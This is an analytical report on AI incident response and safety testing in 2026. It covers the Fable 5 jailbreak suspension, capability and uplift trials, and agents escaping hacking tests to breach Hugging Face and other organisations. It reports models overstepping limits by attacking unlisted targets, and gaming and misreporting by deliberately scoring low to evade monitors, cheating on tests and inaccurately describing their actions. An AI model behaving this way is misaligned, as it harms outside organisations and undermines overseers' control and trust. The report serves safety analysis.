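The EU responded by investigating X and passing a new law against AI tools that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the European Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users. The investigation of X was still open. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or only had to enforce the existing one, since large platforms already had to assess such risks and X's reports had never assessed Grok.

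### Who ordered the suspension of Fable 5, and why?

Fable 5 is the only case here in which a company shut a system down for everyone because of a government order, and officials gave that order when no one was known to have been harmed. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. It was a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to make it safe for the public. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, or a way past the safeguards.

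Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on both models at President Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic could no longer let any foreign national use them without approval. It could not reliably check nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

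The reason Lutnick gave in his letter was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Dawn report based on a copy that Reuters saw. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that he gave no details of the concern.

The administration and Anthropic also disagree about what happened in the hours before. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and another source accused the company of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take the models down, with no explanation of the threat.

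The evidence was thin for a recall. With the jailbreak, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. Other experts made a similar point in an open letter. A government official said the government had run its own tests before acting.

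Getting the model back took longer. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first changes. Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access on 1 July. No harm had been reported, so there is no way to show that the controls reduced it. If other models could do the same work, the controls did little to hinder attackers while they were in place.

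### How long each decision took

| Case | First warning | Main restriction | Days | Who decided | Did the harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025, launch | 27 April, new instructions; rollback from 28 April | 3 | OpenAI | Back to its earlier level |
| GPT-4o retirement | 26 August 2025, Raine lawsuit | 13 February 2026 | 171 | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Character.AI, under-18s | 22 October 2024, Garcia lawsuit | 25 November 2025 | 399 | Character.AI | Unknown |
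| Grok images on X | 31 December 2025, surge in requests | 8 January 2026, paying users only; 14 January, wider block | 8 and 14 | X and xAI | Yes on X, much less clearly elsewhere |
| Fable 5 | 11 June 2026, Amazon's call | 12 June | 1 | US Commerce Department, at Trump's direction | No reported harm to measure |
| EU ban on "nudifier" tools | 31 December 2025, the same surge | 2 December 2026 | 336 | EU lawmakers | Too early to tell |

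The severity of the harm does not explain these times well. The Character.AI case took longest, although the warning was a child's death, and the fastest decision involved no known victim. Feared harm does not explain the times well either. It could account for the Fable 5 decision, since officials worried about what hackers might do with it, but OpenAI had not even tested its update for flattery, so that response should have taken far longer than three days.

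The visibility of a problem is a better explanation, though it doesn't fit every case. Anyone could see Grok's images and the screenshots of ChatGPT's flattery, while Character.AI's conversations stayed on teenagers' phones. But open-ended chat for teenagers continued for another year after Garcia's lawsuit made news around the world in October 2024. And hardly anyone could see the Fable jailbreak, but it was enough that Jassy knew about it and could contact the right people.

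Regulators didn't act quickly even where the law was clear. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, yet Ofcom and the Commission were still investigating many months later. The fastest action, Lutnick's letter, had perhaps the weakest legal basis. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because it used powers that Congress never designed for publicly available AI systems.

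The explanation that best fits these cases is the commercial cost to whoever makes the decision. OpenAI had the previous version of GPT-4o ready and lost little by restoring it, and it retired the model for good once hardly anyone chose it. X had just recorded the highest engagement in its history, according to its head of product, and it first responded by limiting the feature to paying users. Character.AI gave up its under-18 users, who it said were less than a tenth of the total, only after a year of lawsuits. Taking Fable 5 offline was very expensive for Anthropic, but Lutnick made that decision and didn't have to pay for it.

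That answer is tentative because it rests on six decisions, two of them about GPT-4o and two prompted by Grok. These decisions are well known because somebody acted, so products that nobody restricted are missing. The starting dates are also debatable. Counting from the death of Garcia's son would add eight months to the Character.AI case.

Another explanation, that decisions come faster when a problem appears suddenly, fits about as well. The three fastest decisions all followed sudden events: an update, a surge in requests, and a newly discovered jailbreak. GPT-4o's retirement and Character.AI's change concerned harm that had built up slowly in private conversations. The table has no case of a slow harm with an easy fix, which would help to separate the two explanations.

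### How drugs and other products come off the market

Medicines regulators assume that some harms will appear only after a drug goes on sale, because trials are too small to find rare ones, so they keep collecting evidence. In the United States, a company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction to its drug has 15 days to report it to the Food and Drug Administration. Doctors and patients can also report directly, and neither they nor the company has to prove that the drug caused the reaction.

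Analysts then search the reports for a signal, meaning a pattern that deserves investigation. One simple measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = share of this drug's reports that mention the reaction / share of other drugs' reports that mention it

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would work for chatbots too. In an invented example, a regulator has 200 reports about one chatbot, 30 of which mention delusions, and 1,000 reports about all other chatbots, 50 of which mention them. The shares are 15% and 5%, so the PRR is 3. Analysts commonly look more closely at a ratio of 2 or more if there are at least three cases and the difference is unlikely to be chance.

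The ratio can be calculated without knowing how many people use each chatbot. But it doesn't establish cause, a single famous lawsuit can inflate it by prompting more reports, and it doesn't detect faults that all chatbots share.

When a safety signal triggers a review of a drug, the regulator can ask for another study, add a warning to the label, limit who may take the drug or, as a last resort, withdraw it. The process for consumer products is faster. An American manufacturer has 24 hours to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a possible substantial hazard, and if it starts a recall within 20 working days, it can usually avoid an official finding that the product is dangerous.

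Drug regulation is often slow. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, about four years after a large trial had found more heart attacks among people taking it than among those taking an older painkiller. Merck had argued that the older drug was protecting people's hearts, and the trial again lacked a measure of how many heart attacks would have happened without either drug. A later trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo settled the argument. OpenAI replaced a model worldwide in about a day, so slow fixes aren't the main difficulty with chatbots.

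### The steps that chatbots lack

The first gap is in reporting. An American doctor who suspects that a chatbot has worsened a patient's psychosis has no equivalent of the drug-reporting system to use, and California's portal is for critical safety incidents. A useful report would also have to identify the product. Drugs have names and batch numbers, but a chatbot can change between conversations without the user knowing. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

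The reports also need common terms, since OpenAI and Anthropic still count different things. Gomez and colleagues point out that if some harm is always present, a rule triggered by any harm would always be in force. The preset limits they propose for warning signs would avoid this, and banks already use such limits for fraud losses.

There is also no agreed point at which a signal should lead to action. The nearest thing is a scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic proposed after the Fable suspension and is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

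- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first point. A scale like this could have given Lutnick and Anthropic something specific to argue about on 12 June. But companies that stand to lose sales are helping to write it, and no similar scale exists for the harms in the Character.AI and GPT-4o cases.

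Even when there is agreement on what should trigger a restriction, someone needs suitable powers to impose it. Lutnick used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners, to deal with a faulty safeguard. A drug regulator in his position could have ordered a warning or limited certain uses while it investigated. Somebody should also check whether a restriction worked. Reporters and nonprofits did this for Grok, but no before-and-after count of serious harm appears to exist for teenagers on Character.AI or people who relied on GPT-4o.

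### Can anyone weigh the risks of a tool with no single use?

A drug regulator weighs a medicine's risks against its benefits for a particular illness. A chatbot writes code, plans holidays and listens to people in despair, so it's fair to object that nobody could add up all its benefits and compare them with its harms. This would be a serious problem if withdrawal were the only option, because a regulator could prevent the deaths only by also removing useful functions such as holiday planning.

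But regulators rarely need that total, even for drugs. Thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects when pregnant women took it, and companies withdrew it in the early 1960s. It later returned as a treatment for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy. The substance was the same, but regulators judged each use and each group of patients separately.

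Most of the decisions in the table were narrow. X blocked one kind of image and left Grok's other functions alone. Character.AI closed one feature to one age group. OpenAI only had to decide whether its update was worse than the version before it, which is much easier than deciding whether ChatGPT does more good than harm. None of these decisions required a chatbot to have a single intended use, and developers already have data on how people use their products.

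The objection has more force when the useful ability and the dangerous one are the same. Moussouris said that Amazon's researchers had found flaws by asking the kind of question a system's defenders would ask. A filter that stops attackers from asking it will also stop some defenders, as Anthropic's new one apparently does. A regulator could still decide who gets access to such an ability, much as regulators decide who may prescribe a dangerous drug. But it would need to know how much the ability helps attackers and defenders, and in June 2026 the government and Anthropic disagreed even about whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new.

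## What can show that a more capable system is dangerous before it does harm?

The dispute over Fable 5 was about harm that had not happened, and the worst harms that people expect from more capable systems haven't happened either. So the evidence about them has to come from tests, experiments and accidents that stopped short of disaster.

Waiting for a track record works badly when disasters are rare. Suppose a medical chatbot kills 100 people a year, one at a time, while an AI system that runs a power grid has a 1% chance each year of a failure that kills 10,000. Both kill an average of 100 people a year. The chatbot's first deaths would come within weeks, though somebody would still have to trace them to it. The grid system would probably still have a perfect record after 30 years, since the chance of no failure in that time is 0.99^30, or 74%.

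If the grid system's true risk of failure were 0.1% a year, it would have a 97% chance of running for 30 years without a failure. Such a record would therefore do little to distinguish a fairly safe system from one ten times as dangerous. Engineers would need about 300 years without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1% a year, and they would have replaced the system many times by then.

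### How the expected harms differ

A single event could be much larger than anything chatbots have done so far, and many copies of one model can fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an AI agent that has a one-in-1,000 chance of wiping the company's data in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, about one company a year loses its data, and the chance of ten or more doing so in the same year is about one in nine million. If the agents share a flaw that the same event sets off everywhere, the average is still one company a year, but all 1,000 lose their data at once about once in 1,000 years, and none do in the other years.

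A flaw in a chatbot can already affect everyone who uses it, as when OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering. But when a chatbot gives bad advice, each user still has to act on it, and a friend or pharmacist may step in first. An agent that can act for itself removes that chance to intervene. Agents may also influence one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages and files during a test in July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

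Damage may also spread before anyone can correct it. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but nobody can recall a virus, or a model that people have already downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found that two recent downloadable models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, once a closed model has a dangerous ability, everyone else would have less than a year to prepare before a downloadable model has it too.

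### What a capability test measures

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous when asked to. To test hacking, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. A model that solves isolated puzzles may still fail to get through a whole network.

Progress can look sudden when an attack has many steps. If an attack takes 20 steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time and can't retry, it completes the attack 12% of the time. At 99% a step, it succeeds 82% of the time. So a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. By spring 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and AISI took this as a sign that the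 gains weren't limited to one family of models.

A test can easily understate what a model can do. Testers usually cap the computing power an agent may use, and AISI found that raising the cap changed how hard a task agents could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A well-funded attacker could use more computing power than the testers allowed. Scores can also be too high, because a model that cheats may pass without having the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Even when a model succeeds without cheating, the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against a real company unless the simulated defences resemble the company's own.

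Refusals distort scores too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of hands-on knowledge about making biological weapons, on which OpenAI treats 80% as a warning level. Astra scored 63% but refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score was 90%. The true figure is probably between the two, and OpenAI used the higher one to be cautious.

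A model could also hide its ability. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra deliberately did badly on tests without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI had provoked this behaviour, so it isn't evidence that Astra hides its abilities unprompted. But it does show that a model can fake a low score, which makes low scores less reassuring.

### The case for rating Astra Critical

OpenAI's first warning that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity was based on a few days of internal tests (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Critical means, roughly, that an AI can break into many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI gathered more evidence before confirming the rating.

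Some of the evidence was weaker than it looked. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

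The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI gave Astra common research tools, up to 64 helper agents and the source code of a widely used browser. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

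OpenAI also hired outside testers. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports giving the model 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. These results weaken the case for a rating that depends on beating hardened systems. OpenAI's own experts reported success against two systems, a browser and an operating system, rather than "many".

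The disagreement may come partly from differences in effort, since OpenAI let Astra work for more than a day with dozens of helpers, and AISI's results suggest that a bigger budget can make a large difference. OpenAI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened". On a strict reading, the published evidence doesn't quite establish the rating. OpenAI still had good reason to choose that rating, because test scores are a lower bound on what a model can do, and underrating a model is more dangerous than overrating it.

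### A trial with 153 novices

Capability tests don't measure how much a model would help the person using it. Astra scored 56% on a set of virology problems on which human experts averaged 22%, but that doesn't show it could guide a beginner through an experiment. An uplift trial measures this help directly, by comparing people who have an AI system with people who have only the tools they would otherwise use.

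Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either only the internet (76 people) or the internet plus the leading chatbots with safety filters off (77 people). In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a type of virus common in gene therapy.

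The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as it had.

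Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial counts against the idea that mid-2025 models made beginners many times more successful, but it doesn't prove that chatbots give them no help.

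The participants' experience helps explain the gap between test scores and laboratory results. The chatbots often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners have trouble spotting such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

The trial is also old for this field. It ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and its results came out in February 2026. Those models were more than a year old when OpenAI released Astra. No trial of this size appears to have tested the models of 2026. People have also had another year of practice with chatbots, while the trial's participants got four hours of training.

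The trial also did not test everything needed to make a weapon. The participants got a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Because they were novices, the trial does not measure how much a model might help an expert, who could recognise its mistakes and ask better questions.

### Three million clean trials

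For failures that happen rarely, the number of trials becomes the main problem. If a failure has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below three in 10,000. Ruling out a one-in-a-million fault at the same confidence level takes about three million simulated users.

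For catastrophic failures, even that is far too few. Suppose people will give a system a billion tasks, and no one would accept more than a 1% chance of a catastrophe among them. The chance of catastrophe per task then has to be below one in 100 billion. Showing this would take 300 billion trials without a catastrophe, which is 300 times the number of tasks people will give the system.

The arithmetic is also valid only if the trials are independent, they resemble real use and someone would notice a failure. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to a thousand. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a billion trials without a failure may reveal little about how it behaves in real use. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card, saying that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable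 in other settings.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time but still answer it once in a million tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by estimating the probability of an answer to each request, instead of recording a pass or a fail. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful answer, which is much quicker than asking a million times.

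As a test includes more requests, the chance *p* that its riskiest request gets a harmful answer tends to rise. Jones and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log *p* by roughly the same factor. The invented example below uses a factor of two-thirds.

| Requests | −log₁₀ p | Chance that the riskiest request works | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
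| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who made each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see 1,000 refusals and might conclude that the model was safe. But the forecast is that, among a million requests, at least one would probably work about once in 15 tries. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test, so an unusual batch can skew the forecast.

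They tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, among other things. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer. Across all test sizes, 72% were. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it gives developers false confidence.

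The forecasts' average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the other 28% must typically have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more. Many of those errors involve probabilities so small that the difference hardly matters, but a developer can't always know that in advance.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts only for sets of requests up to a thousand times larger than the ones they tested, while a popular chatbot handles billions of requests. They also drew both sets from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their approach when a request fails. The forecasts cover only behaviour that testers have thought to measure, and they predict whether a model will give a harmful answer, not whether anyone could use it.

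### What AI agents reached in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents in tests or training acted against real organisations or got onto the internet when they should have been offline. These incidents were mostly near misses, and they are the closest thing to field evidence of how more capable systems fail.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes how OpenAI's agents got out of a hacking test, took over outsiders' accounts and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

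At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, with some of the breaches dating back to April. One of the models had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

AISI had its own incident, in which an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet in ten of 122 runs of a hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that AISI's security system flagged unusual data leaving the test on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In its technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, AISI describes the attempts as unsuccessful and says it knows of no real-world harm.

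| Where it happened | What the agents reached | Damage found | Time until someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hacking test, July | Outside accounts and Hugging Face's systems | Unauthorised access | 9 days from the start until OpenAI identified its own agents |
| Anthropic tests, from April | Three organisations | Breaches, and a harmful package on 15 systems | Disclosed after more than three months in the earliest cases |
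| AISI test, July | Real people and organisations online | None known | 3 days |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | A public chatbot | None reported | 15 minutes |

OpenAI noticed the September incident quickly because it had greatly expanded its monitoring. But it then took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause a run if they can't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top priority, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

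An experimental OpenAI model also accessed a database belonging to Australia's health system (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). "Accessed" could mean anything from opening a page to copying patients' records, so the word alone doesn't show how serious this was.

These cases have some advantages over a simulation. The targets were real, and a victim is harmed just as much if the agent believed it was still in an exercise. The failures also weren't especially rare. AISI saw the behaviour in ten of 122 runs (8%), and at that rate about 35 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But testers did need to be watching what the agents did outside the task.

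But these cases are weaker evidence about ordinary use. Most of the agents had instructions to hack something, and testers often turn safeguards off to see a model's full ability. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI reported, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two with its cyber filters disabled. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it was using for the public in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This offers some reassurance to ChatGPT's users, but less to organisations that an agent can reach during a test, when safeguards may be off.

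The number of reports is also a poor measure of how fast the problem is growing. CyberScoop reports that AISI and a private security tester came forward after OpenAI and Anthropic did. The models may have become more dangerous that summer, or more people may have begun checking their records. Anthropic's cases from April suggest that more checking explains at least part of the rise in reports.

### Two tests that disagree about Astra

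After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would do something similar. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong, and added decoys that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of runs. Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol.

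AISI got the opposite result. In its simulations, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, Astra attacked unlisted targets after testers had told it that anything not on the list was off limits. Sometimes it recognised that an action was outside the limits but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

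One possible reason for the difference is that AISI counted completed attacks. A more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts, so Astra's rate could be higher even if it was no more inclined to break the rules. OpenAI's decoy test closely resembled an incident that had already led the company to strengthen its training, so Astra may have learned to behave well in that kind of situation but not more generally. AISI also warned that the models it tested may have detected that they were in a simulation, and it tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

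So neither result measures how often Astra misbehaves for customers. But a company that had run only the decoy test would have concluded that Astra stayed within its limits, and AISI only had to use a different scenario to find that Astra often exceeded them.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done. Mint reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions.

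The model also showed less "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes difficult. This improvement may be connected to the model getting worse at staying within its limits. An agent that keeps going is more useful, but when the obstacle is a restriction, it can end up finding a way round it. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI finds this balance difficult and plans to investigate what caused the decline.

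The intrusions don't appear to have caused the decision directly. Jain's stated reasons came from internal tests, and OpenAI said that the incident of 20 September involved a different model. The intrusions probably mattered indirectly, because they had shown what an agent that exceeds its authority can do to outsiders, and OpenAI had already paused work on its most capable models when the news came out. Both would have made it hard to release a model that week that was more likely to exceed its authority.

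Rai reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but published the results on 28 September, the day news of the shelving broke. By then, customers had been using the model for more than three weeks.

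## Does coping with today's harms show that larger ones can be managed?

OpenAI has long argued for releasing models before anyone fully understands them. Under this policy, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, sees what goes wrong, corrects it, and applies the lessons to the next one. The argument implies that ChatGPT's failures so far have been useful practice for managing more dangerous systems. If it is wrong, a company could get steadily better at handling flattery and bad medical advice and still be unprepared for an attack on a power grid.

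### The case for gradual release

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for releasing a series of less powerful systems before artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's term for systems that are generally smarter than people. OpenAI wanted people and governments to learn "while the stakes are relatively low", because it thought society might have only one chance to get AGI right if it arrived suddenly. It also promised to change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and dangers of releasing models shifted.

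Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the policy depends on AI progressing continuously. OpenAI had come to believe that it does, and so that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. Under its older view, AI would progress in one great leap, and developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI gave the example of GPT-2, a text generator that it at first withheld in 2019.

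Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history, according to Fortune (2025). He had worked on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages over nine months, and he considered that an example of gradual release. The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. Brundage thought a company should go slowly until it has reason to speed up. He feared that OpenAI's new account would let a company carry on until somebody proved that danger was imminent.

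### What OpenAI changed in 2026

Altman said in 2024 that more capable models would need more granular release (Stanford eCorner, *Responsible AI Deployment*, 2024). In *Our principles* (April 2026), he extended this policy to defences outside the company, such as countermeasures that work against any new pathogen. He also expected periods when developers would have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further.

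OpenAI restated the argument more fully in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the day it worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The paper describes how a model built to work unattended for long periods had earlier got round restrictions while staff were trying it out, in ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that can pause a task if its overall course looks wrong. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged the misses to be minor. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

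That is a fair example of learning from failure, but the word "deployment" had changed meaning. In 2023 it meant giving the public a weaker system so that society could adapt. By July 2026 it also covered letting some employees use a strong system under supervision. Internal use of this kind is safer, but outsiders learn only what the company publishes, and society gets no practice in adapting to the system.

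After OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Altman said it was "a good time to slow down", in remarks quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. So OpenAI changed its plans, as it had promised in 2023, without giving up the principle.

### Four premises

An opinion piece in The Hill complained that Altman had never made clear how releasing products repeatedly would solve their safety problems. Four premises would fill the gap:

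1. Harms appear first in a small form.
2. Somebody notices them.
3. Correction outpaces growth, both in the number of users and in what the systems can do.
4. Later harms resemble earlier ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over.

Harms have mostly started small so far. Chatbots have hurt people one at a time, and the agents that escaped from tests in 2026 did little known damage. But copies of a more capable model could share a flaw and fail together, so the first failure might be large.

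Whether people notice a harm depends on how visible it is. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, while Sophie Rottenberg's conversations were discovered only by chance.

The evidence on how well companies correct harms is mixed. The rate of bad replies from ChatGPT to people in distress has probably fallen faster than its number of users has grown, but Character.AI took more than a year after the first lawsuit to end open-ended chat for teenagers. New models now come out much more often than once a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and about eleven weeks later Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, was writing about its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, a fault that takes a year to recognise and fix would last through four or five releases.

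The weakest premise is that later harms will resemble earlier ones. OpenAI conceded in a 2025 statement that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Astra, for example, did well on a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident but often exceeded its limits in AISI's test, which used a different scenario.

The argument fails if any one of its four premises fails. If each had an 80% chance of holding for some new danger, and they were independent, the chance that all four held would be 41%. The real chance would probably be higher, because the premises aren't independent, since a small and visible harm is also easier to correct.

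Releasing a powerful system gradually is still better than building it in secret and releasing it all at once, which would make the first failure as large as possible. But fixing the last system's problems doesn't settle whether to build the next one yet.

### Is there time to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think courts and regulators will usually have time to adjust to AI, as they did with earlier technologies. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet. Somebody has to turn an invention into products, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around those products, which can take decades. Safety rules slow adoption further in fields where mistakes kill people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and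 Kapoor clarified that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, as some readers had thought.

ChatGPT looks like a counterexample because it reached 1.2 billion weekly users in under four years. The original essay distinguishes between trying a tool and depending on it, citing an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. This distinction answers the objection well for offices and factories but poorly for psychological harm, since a lonely teenager can start confiding in a chatbot tonight without any organisation having to change first.

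The agents that attacked Hugging Face raise a different problem, because they did their damage during testing, before any customer had adopted them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reply that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. But they say more capable agents will need better methods, tools that make those methods easy to use, and companies that are organised to use them and liable for what their agents do. If these conditions are met, they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up.

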